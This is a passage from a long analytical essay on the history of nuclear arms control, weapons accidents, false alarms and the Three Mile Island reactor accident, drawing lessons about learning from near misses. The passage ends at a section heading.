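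Zaidi and Dafoe describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in this sequence. A survey of raw materials came first, so the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits at the start. The United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process without losing much. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared it to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and the Americans asked to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States should be free to make bombs through most of the process.

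Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would outlaw atomic weapons first. His draft treaty, described in a press report from that June, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, gave countries three months to destroy existing stocks and six months to pass laws against violations. Since only the United States had any stocks, it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. When critics complained that the plan left each country to punish itself, Gromyko replied that the Security Council could impose sanctions, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported in July. But he also insisted on keeping the veto, which would have let his government block any sanctions against it.

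Gromyko wanted a halt first and verification later, while Baruch wanted a series of verified steps with the halt at the end. Each proposed the order that put most of the early risk on the other side. Between rivals, each step can shift an advantage from one to the other, and no sequence is neutral when only one side has the bomb. A company releasing its own product in steps doesn't face this difficulty.

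Baruch's attack on the veto got most of the public attention but probably mattered less. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported in 1946 that delegates privately called the idea "unrealistic". Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was irrelevant because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by war, whatever the Security Council did.

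In December 1946 the UN commission adopted a report that broadly followed the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, which reprints press coverage from the time, Gromyko was still asking for an early ban that morning. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

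A fairer sequence might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for it to fail. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and would not accept foreign inspectors, who might have exposed targets for an American attack. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

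Many American officials were no keener. They saw the bomb as a way to defend Europe with a much smaller army, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948, a year before the Soviet test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart. By mid-1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and the Soviet government also had propaganda in mind. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case, and that historians know far more about the American decisions than the Soviet ones. It doesn't prove that rivals can never agree to control a new weapon early, but here recognising the danger while there were few bombs was clearly not enough to produce an agreement.

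### The controls that came later

Governments then built narrower controls one at a time, usually after something had frightened them.

President Eisenhower proposed the **International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)** in December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested a partly fusion-powered weapon, and the agency began work in July 1957. It helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, began in the early 1960s and at first covered only the plants and materials that countries submitted. The agency inspects reactors that countries own, which is close to the arrangement Barnard and colleagues rejected in 1946.

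During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, formal messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his final acceptance read out on the radio to save time. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, the hotline, which opened at the end of August. It used teleprinters because written messages seemed less open to misunderstanding than telephone calls.

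**The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).** France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in October 1964. Between the two tests, President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Under it, five countries kept their weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

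**The SALT agreements.** In November 1966 the US defence secretary announced that the Soviet Union was deploying missile defences. Officials feared that each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, and in May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. Neither limited how many warheads each missile could carry, so both sides fitted several to one missile and their warhead totals kept rising. A second agreement, signed in 1979, never took effect as a treaty. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, a campaign group's essay, credits SALT with helping to make possible the later treaties that reduced arsenals. That seems fair, but those reductions began only in 1987, as the Cold War was ending.

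In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978.

**Stronger inspections after Iraq.** Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted regular IAEA inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site the agency had been visiting for years. Iraq had been enriching uranium partly with large electromagnets, a Manhattan Project method that many experts had considered obsolete. The agency's regular inspections had checked what Iraq declared. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which countries declare far more and inspectors can visit undeclared places and take environmental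 samples. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 countries have accepted it.

| Event | Control | Delay after the event | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test of a partly fusion-powered weapon, August 1953 | IAEA begins work, July 1957 | About 4 years | 12 |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline opens, August 1963 | 10 months | 18 |
| First Chinese test, October 1964 | NPT takes effect, March 1970 | Just over 5 years | 25 |
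| US announcement of Soviet missile defences, November 1966 | First SALT agreements, May 1972 | 5½ years | 27 |
| First Indian test, May 1974 | Export rules, early 1978 | Almost 4 years | 32 |
| Discovery of Iraq's programme, mid-1991 | Model Additional Protocol, May 1997 | About 6 years | 52 |

The delay depends partly on where one starts counting. The NPT came just over five years after the Chinese test but almost 25 years after Hiroshima. The table includes only events that led to a control, so it omits dangers that governments did nothing about.

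Still, the hotline came much faster than the rest. The crisis had frightened both leaders badly, and a teleprinter link didn't require either of them to give up a weapon or a secret. Agreements on arms, exports and inspection required governments to give up something they valued, and took about four to six years. In the previous section's model of warning and response, a response time of five and a half years leaves about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe in the meantime if catastrophes come once every 50 years on average, and about a 6% chance if they come once every two years.

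Only some of these controls were prompted by failures. *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2026 commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, says cooperation became possible after a series of security incidents and near misses. This fits the hotline, but the NPT had more to do with the spread of working bombs. It also followed a change in the balance of power. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping further spread. If so, the arms race helped create the conditions for controlling it.

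### Have the controls held?

The best evidence that the controls worked is that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. The number of warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. The inspection rules also improved after their failure in Iraq.

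The treaties were not the only reason for this. Some countries felt safe under American protection, and others decided that a bomb would cost too much. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under strong American pressure. But the NPT probably made such pressure easier to apply, because a government caught with a secret programme had broken its promise. A country that wanted to reassure its neighbours could also let the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities.

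The timing of the controls is one reason to doubt that they worked. The world already had about 38,000 warheads when the NPT took effect, and the superpowers began to cut their arsenals only when their rivalry eased. The controls may therefore have depended on good relations more than they created them. If so, they should weaken when relations get worse.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. In May the NPT review conference became the third in a row to end without consensus, even after its chair had cut the draft text down to the treaty's most basic principles. France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal. India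 and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for several days in 2025.

Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War treaties to three roughly equal nuclear powers. Equal limits can satisfy two countries, but if each of three countries wants as many weapons as its two rivals combined, no set of limits can satisfy all of them.

New START also shows a weakness in agreements that include a date for revision. The treaty was to last ten years and could be extended once by up to five, which the two governments did in 2021. It had no fallback, so when it expired without agreement on new limits, the old ones ended. An expiry date gives governments an occasion to update a rule, but if they can't agree, the agreement's default determines whether the old rule stays in force.

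The NPT remains in force and the IAEA still carries out inspections, so it is too early to say the whole system has failed. Controls on the spread of nuclear weapons have a much better record than controls on the arsenals of countries that already had them. Neither record supports the idea that governments introduced the weapons in careful steps.

### What the absence of nuclear war can prove

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but we can infer less about the level of risk from this than many people think.

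There was no nuclear war in the 77 years from August 1949, when a second country got the bomb, to 2026. By the rule of three, we can say with 95% confidence only that the risk averaged less than 3/77, or about 4%, a year. That upper bound is equivalent to about one nuclear war every 26 years.

If the risk of nuclear war was 1% a year, the chance of 77 years without one was 0.99^77, or about 46%. If the risk was 0.1% a year, the chance was about 93%, only twice as high. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of about two-thirds. If the true figure is 1%, the next 77 years have a 54% chance of including a nuclear war.

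These calculations treat the risk as constant and the years as independent, but neither is true. Much of the danger probably fell in a few crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, so we can learn little from a quiet year in the 1990s about the risk in a confrontation among three large nuclear powers. There is also a selection effect. If a full-scale nuclear war would have left nobody to study history, then anyone studying it will find that no such war occurred, however high the risk was.

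The selection problem is less serious for smaller attacks. If the United States had dropped a few nuclear bombs in Korea or Vietnam, many people would have survived to record it. American leaders considered using nuclear weapons in Korea and decided against it. Their decision is evidence of restraint, although it does not show how leaders would behave if they believed that an attack on their own country had begun.

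Even if we knew that the risk had been low, we would not know why. Fear of retaliation may have kept the peace, in which case the weapons themselves were much of the reason for it. A moral taboo on using them, the treaties, the hotline or luck could also have kept the peace, and we can't rerun the Cold War without one of these to measure its effect. Occasions when a nuclear explosion or a nuclear war nearly happened are more informative than a count of peaceful years, because investigators can sometimes find out what prevented the disaster.

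## What did accidents and false alarms with nuclear weapons teach?

American nuclear weapons have burned, broken apart and fallen out of aircraft, but none has accidentally exploded with a nuclear yield. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver (2014) counts more than 30 accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960 alone. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. These events came before any catastrophe and mostly stayed contained, so they met two of the five conditions for learning safely. To meet the other three, people had to notice what had nearly happened, judge how closely it resembled the greater danger, and act before the next accident.

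### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The first fatal accidents happened in a laboratory. Plutonium can sustain a chain reaction if there is enough of it, or if surrounding material reflects escaping neutrons back in. Physicists at Los Alamos measured how close a bomb core was to this point by moving reflecting material closer to it by hand, which they called "tickling the dragon's tail".

The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice* describes Harry Daghlian working alone late at night on 21 August 1945. He dropped a heavy reflecting brick onto the core, removed it by hand, and died within a month. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a hollow metal hemisphere over the same core when the screwdriver he was using to hold it slightly open slipped. An account in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* describes a blue light and a wave of heat before Slotin knocked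 the pieces apart with his hands. He died nine days later, and the seven other people in the room survived.

APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) reports that the laboratory stopped all hands-on experiments of this kind and switched to remotely controlled machines only after the second death. Daghlian's accident had been a clear warning, since it involved the same core and a similar procedure, and everyone at the laboratory knew what had gone wrong. Wartime urgency explains why physicists had first worked by hand, but the war had been over for more than eight months when Slotin died.

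The eventual remedy, keeping operators at a distance, was a good one because it did not depend on anyone being careful. Later experiments at Los Alamos also ran out of control, but the operators were too far away to be hurt.

### A test larger than its forecast

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but got 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

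Nobody could stop the radioactive fallout once it was in the air. It reached inhabited islands, and the navy evacuated the islanders only after they had received heavy doses. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

The physicists soon understood their mistake about the lithium. The organisers revised their forecasts, greatly enlarged the danger zone and resumed testing less than four weeks later. The next test yielded 11 megatons, against an original forecast of 4, and the one after that yielded roughly a tenth of what they expected. They corrected this particular error quickly, but their forecasts did not become reliable. Public anger over fallout also helped bring about test bans, but that larger political response took years.

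A remote test site is supposed to contain failures. But at Bikini, the size of the danger zone was based on the same forecast that the test was meant to check, so the error in the physics also made the safety plan wrong.

### Bombs in crashing aircraft

In the early 1950s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear core separate until shortly before use, so a crash could set off the bomb's ordinary explosives but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, the United States began to replace these bombs with sealed weapons that had the core already in place and relied on switches and sensors for safety. Earlier crashes without a nuclear explosion were therefore poor evidence that the new weapons were safe.

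The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, shows that in 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor". A briefing for President Eisenhower that August put the probability so low that "it approaches zero". Specialists at Sandia were less sure, writing in 1959 that keeping weapons ready for use meant "playing percentages" with safety, and that others might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

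On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute almost undamaged. Weaver explains that the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a switch in the "safe" position, kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. The second bomb fell freely and broke apart. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts the bomb needed to detonate.

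Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in a secret 1969 memo. Wellerstein's *The Final Switch* (2013) notes that Jones was correcting a popular account that had exaggerated the size of the bombs, among other errors. Jones still concluded that only one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. He also found several cases in which shorted wires or human error had armed such a switch in flight.

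The accident badly frightened Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, but not much changed at first. Sandia's investigators recommended speeding up a modification already under way for that family of bombs. The air force still kept armed bombers in the air around the clock.

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares in Spain, killing seven airmen. The ordinary explosives in two of its four bombs detonated on impact and scattered plutonium. American teams removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation and took until April to recover a bomb from the sea. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland. One crew member died, and fire destroyed all four bombs, again spreading radioactive material. The United States ended routine airborne alert the next day, which Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out was seven years after Goldsboro.

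Goldsboro was probably closer to a nuclear explosion than either of the later accidents, but it led to much less change. The accidents at Palomares and Thule contaminated allied territory, and governments could not hide this from the world's press. By 1968 the growing number of missiles had also made the flights less necessary, so it is hard to say how much of the decision to end them came from learning about risk and how much from embarrassment.

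### Locks, limits and safer circuits

Another worry was that someone might use a weapon without authorization. In 1960 members of Congress visiting Europe found American bombs mounted on allied aircraft, sometimes guarded by a single American soldier. One response was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a weapon. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, dates its arrival to 1960. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons assigned to NATO in June 1962. The navy's submarine missiles did not have them at any point during the Cold War.

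A lock protects mainly against theft and unauthorised use, so officials also needed to decide how much risk of accidents was acceptable. A study from the late 1950s assumed that the public would tolerate bomb accidents about as often as natural disasters. Weaver reports that it recommended a maximum yearly chance of accidental explosion of one in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb and one in 125 for an atomic bomb. Other agencies used different methods, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or to the whole arsenal.

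In March 1968 Carl Walske, the defence department's senior official for atomic energy, settled on limits that American weapons still have to meet. Before a crew sends the first arming signal, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be no more than:

- one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
- one in a million for each accident or other abnormal exposure.

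The chance of a nuclear explosion must also be below one in a million if the explosives go off at a single point, as they might in a crash. If every weapon met the limit for accidents, a thousand crashes with one bomb each would carry about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a nuclear explosion.

Nobody could show by counting crashes that a weapon met this limit, because by the rule of three that would take about 3 million crashes without an explosion. Sandia's safety engineers concluded that the few dozen accidents so far could not support any meaningful estimate, because conditions would be different in the next one.

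The engineers instead began to study how parts behave when they burn or break, and the results surprised them. Wires on opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and impacts forced switches shut. The engineers kept the ruined parts in a room they called the "burned board room" and showed them to managers and visiting officials. Within two years they had developed a new approach, called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

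In this approach, barriers keep stray energy away from the parts that cause a detonation. They let energy through only in response to a specific signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. Since no barrier can withstand every fire, some part that the weapon needs to detonate must fail permanently before the barriers do. Like the remote-controlled machines at Los Alamos, these measures don't depend on anyone reacting correctly.

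The approach also made the risk estimates easier to support with tests. If two independent safety systems each fail once in a thousand accidents, both fail together once in a million. By the rule of three, showing this for each system takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, while testing the combined rate directly would take about 3 million. This calculation holds only if the systems fail independently. If one fire in 10,000 defeats both systems at once, the combined risk is about one in 10,000, or a hundred times the limit, however well each system performs in its own tests. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to ensure as a design becomes more complex.

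### Why unsafe weapons stayed in service

By the early 1970s, engineers knew what was wrong with the older weapons and how to fix it. Almost every weapon in the stockpile needed some alteration, but the defence department and the weapons laboratories were reluctant to pay for the work. They mostly added the new features when they were replacing or modernising a weapon anyway.

A formal review in the mid-1970s could not establish how unsafe a weapon might be in some accidents. According to National Security Archive documents, senior officials reasoned that because no accidental detonation had occurred, they could commission more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. NASA's managers later reasoned similarly about foam striking the space shuttle. Sandia's experts objected to the officials' approach and identified four types of weapon that needed "time urgent" attention, including the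 B53, a large bomb. The defence department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979.

The following September, a repairman in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which fell about 70 feet and made the missile's fuel tank leak. Hours later, vapour in the silo exploded, killing one person. The missile's warhead was closely related to the B53, and rescuers recovered it intact.

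In 1990, only half the weapons in the stockpile had the new safety system, 29 years after Goldsboro and more than twenty years after engineers first recommended it. That year an expert panel applied broader criteria, which also covered the spread of plutonium. The summary of its report, *Nuclear weapon safety*, concludes that most of the stockpile would have to be modified or retired to meet those criteria.

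Part of the delay came from a conflict between two aims. A weapon must always work when a president orders its use and never work otherwise. Any device that blocks an accidental signal might also block a real one, so the army resisted an extra switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s. Weaver also blames overconfidence. As long as nothing exploded, people could cite the record as proof that existing designs were good enough.

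### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

A nuclear war could also begin if a government wrongly believed it was under attack. Warning officers have very little time to check whether an alarm is real. Around 1980, missiles launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles launched from submarines would have taken less.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Test software simulating such an attack had fed its data into the live warning system. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) stresses that nothing on the display marked the attack as a glitch, and the same attack appeared on screens at other command centres. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear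 war, but the president was not on board. The alarm ended when officers found that the satellites and radars had detected no missiles.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the incident and wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials sent a rather dismissive reply, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD's main technical remedy was a separate site for testing software, which began operating on 29 September 1980, less than eleven months after the alarm. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) notes that officials approved the site in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

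The separate site was not ready in time for the next alarms, and would not have prevented them. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, received a report that submarines had launched two missiles. The reported number then rose. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD had detected no launches, and other command posts were receiving different numbers. Within minutes everyone had concluded that the reports were false. Another false alarm occurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault.

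Investigators traced both alarms to a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own officers could not see the error.

NORAD changed the format of the test messages, added error checks and gave its officers a display of outgoing messages. Under most conditions, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer had to compare NORAD's reports with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. The fixes for the 1979 and 1980 faults cost more than $16 million, according to *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985), testimony by the head of the GAO, Congress's audit office.

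These repairs were quick and sensible, but they did not solve the wider problem of old and unsuitable computers, which kept producing new faults and were much harder to fix. In 1978 the GAO had recommended replacing them. The defence department promised new ones by 1987, but by the time Bowsher testified, the date had slipped to 1992 at the earliest. He added that false reports had not stopped.

The Soviet Union had a serious false alarm on 26 September 1983, less than a month after its forces had shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite warning system reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He later explained that he did not trust the new system and did not expect a real attack to start with only five missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered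 as rocket exhaust.

Engineers reportedly added a cross-check with another satellite. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook. The public did not learn of the false alarm until the 1990s. Some specialists on Soviet forces doubt that the alarm could have led to war, because Soviet leaders would probably have waited for other evidence.

Petrov reasoned that a real attack would be massive. That reasoning would not have helped the Americans in 1979, when their screens showed a massive attack. NORAD's officers needed a second source of data. The lesson of one false alarm can easily mislead people in the next, and in this case the two sides could not compare their false alarms.

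### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Social scientists disagree about whether good organisation can prevent such accidents. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the Three Mile Island reactor accident, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how well people run them. He called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built.

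A system is dangerous in this way when it is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each failure quickly leads to the next, leaving no time to work out what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its problems seldom become disasters, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

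Perrow thought no style of management could cope with both complexity and tight coupling. Complex systems need operators on the spot who can improvise, whereas tightly coupled systems need strict central procedures that everyone follows without delay. More safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because he did not believe anyone could make them safe enough by learning from their accidents.

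Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick drew the opposite lesson from organisations that seemed to run dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices this school recommends, including backup channels, authority for the people closest to a problem, constant training, a strong safety culture and learning from near misses. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) objects that the school's conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

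The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons partly because they were a hard case for Perrow's theory. There had been no accidental nuclear detonation or war, and the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. If the high-reliability school was right, Sagan should have found evidence in the archives of an organisation that caught small problems early and learned from them.

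Sagan found a series of near-accidents that few people had known about. In *Limits of safety*, a short summary of the research, he gives three reasons for them: backup devices often shared hidden weaknesses, one failure quickly led to others, and the organisations' members had their own interests, which got in the way of learning.

The Thule crash illustrates the first problem. The bomber was there because the air force kept one flying over Thule's radar station, which was used to detect Soviet missiles. If the air force lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. But if the bomber had crashed into the station, the air force would have lost contact with both, and might have mistaken the accident for the start of a war.

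The false alarm of 1979 illustrates the failure to learn. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. Operators had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch just as a satellite came over the horizon. Seventeen years later, NORAD again mixed test data with live warnings. The two incidents were very similar, but the false warnings of 1962 remained virtually unknown for many years, so hardly anyone could have learned from them.

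Incentives, as well as secrecy, made it hard to learn from near misses. Officers who reported one might damage their careers or their service's reputation, and it was easier to blame a cheap chip or a careless operator than the design of the whole system. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 false alarm that there was "complacency" about handling such events. These obstacles are a strong challenge to the high-reliability school, which relies heavily on organisations learning from trial and error.

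It is hard to refute either theory from outcomes alone, because Perrow's supporters can treat every near miss as an accident that almost happened, and his opponents can treat it as one that the organisation prevented. Sagan's evidence about learning is more useful, because one can check whether an organisation changed what it did and whether it repeated the mistake. The record is mixed. The people who fixed NORAD's messages in 1980 learned quickly, unlike those who left the B53 in service.

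### How much was luck?

Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, argues that people are overconfident about nuclear weapons because they attribute good outcomes to good control. He considers an escape lucky if it happened independently of the controls or despite their failure. McNamara said of Goldsboro that a nuclear explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance". The Arms Control Association likewise says "we were lucky" that the false alarms of the Cold War did not start a nuclear war.

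In 1980, Hart and Goldwater concluded instead that the system as a whole had worked, because trained people had recognised the false information from the electronics and prevented any irrevocable step. Their figures partly support this. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have been a threat to North America. Only four incidents led to the next stage, which brought in more senior commanders. The final stage, which would have included the president, had never been used. An alarm therefore had to pass through several more checks before anyone could order a launch.

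Sagan was not reassured, because the checks might have worked less well if a false alarm had coincided with a real Soviet launch or a political crisis. The worry was realistic, since the Soviet Union had fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise on 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the first June alarm. One looked unusual enough to prompt one of the four senior conferences.

Goldsboro is harder to classify. The last switch worked as designed, so a defender of the safeguards can fairly count it as a success. But a short circuit sometimes armed switches of that type, so relying on one could still leave a great deal to luck. If, for illustration, such a switch failed in one crash out of 20, Goldsboro had a 95% chance of ending without a nuclear explosion, but ten similar crashes would have had about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

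The number of safeguards left when an accident stopped is better evidence of how safe the weapons were than the fact that it stopped. Several safeguards were left in the false alarms of June 1980, but only one was left at Goldsboro. The argument that luck prevented disaster is therefore much stronger for the bombs of the early 1960s than for the alarms of 1980, at least in peacetime.

Survivors cannot learn the same thing just from having survived. If someone starts out thinking a 0.1% yearly risk of nuclear war is as likely as a 1% risk, then 77 years without one should leave them thinking the lower risk only twice as likely as the higher, as calculated earlier.

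Some philosophers think even this lets survivors infer too much. They argue that surviving a risk of extinction is no evidence that the risk was high or low, because nobody could have observed their own extinction, so the odds should stay even. On both views, there is a serious chance that the risk was high despite the peaceful record.

Near misses are less affected by this problem, because people survive to study them whether the underlying risk is high or low. If the risk is high, near misses should be more frequent, and more of them should be stopped only by the last safeguard. But historians can use this evidence only if they have access to it. Jones's memo about the switch at Goldsboro became public in 2013, 52 years after the crash.

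## What did reactor accidents change?

Secrecy kept many lessons about nuclear weapons from the people who needed to learn them. Civil reactor operators had much less to hide, but they also missed a warning that could have prevented a serious accident.

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost part of the water supply that carries heat away from its reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record of the event, *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for about 25 minutes before an operator realised what was happening and closed the block valve, a second valve in the same pipe. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and was not damaged.

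Derivan, the supervisor on shift that day, later described the event in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014). His editor notes in the introduction that it began almost exactly as the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did eighteen months later.

### How the warning got lost

The most dangerous part of the Davis-Besse event was a misleading gauge reading. Operators judged how much water the reactor held from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to it. But when a reactor's cooling water starts to boil, steam pushes water up into this tank, so the gauge can read full while the reactor is running out of water. The crew saw the level rise and cut back the emergency cooling.

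Babcock & Wilcox had designed the reactors at both plants. One of its senior engineers warned in February 1978 that operators needed clearer instructions about this, but the company did not send them any. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, raised a similar concern that April. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on to its customers.

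The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979:

1. The main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. Its core still produced a lot of heat, because radioactive material in the fuel went on decaying.
2. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed, so no water got through for eight minutes.
3. The relief valve opened and stuck. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.
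4. The pressuriser gauge rose. The operators' training had taught them not to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency cooling.
5. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the block valve. By then much of the core had boiled dry, and about half of it eventually melted.

The owner had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open at the plant a year before. A light that showed the valve's actual position would have been better.

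A thick containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), a summary for chemical engineers, classes the accident as a near miss. It reports no deaths or injuries and a cost of $973 million.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It found that the operators had made mistakes, but blamed these largely on poor training, confusing procedures and a complacent industry. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told the plants' owners. Three Mile Island's training department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened at other plants. For weeks before the accident, the pipe behind the relief valve had been hot enough that the plant's rules required operators to close the block valve, but nobody did.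 The NRC also had communication failures.

Davis-Besse met most of the five conditions for learning safely. The failure came early, did no lasting harm and closely resembled the later accident. At least two engineers understood what it meant, but nobody with the power to change the operators' instructions acted in time.

The industry was relieved that the Kemeny Commission did not call for a halt to licensing. But the NRC issued no new operating licences for about eleven months while it prepared stricter requirements, including control-room instruments that showed the actual position of relief valves.

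An incident at Davis-Besse on 9 June 1985 tested some of these changes. An operator's error and equipment failures disabled both backup pumps, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety. The steam generators boiled dry in about 15 minutes, and coolant again escaped through the relief valve. This time an operator quickly closed the block valve, and the crew restored the water supply before the core overheated. The NRC then reviewed the reliability of such valves at other plants. The operators had learned to deal with a stuck valve, but the plant could still lose all its cooling pumps at once.

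### Companies that inspect one another

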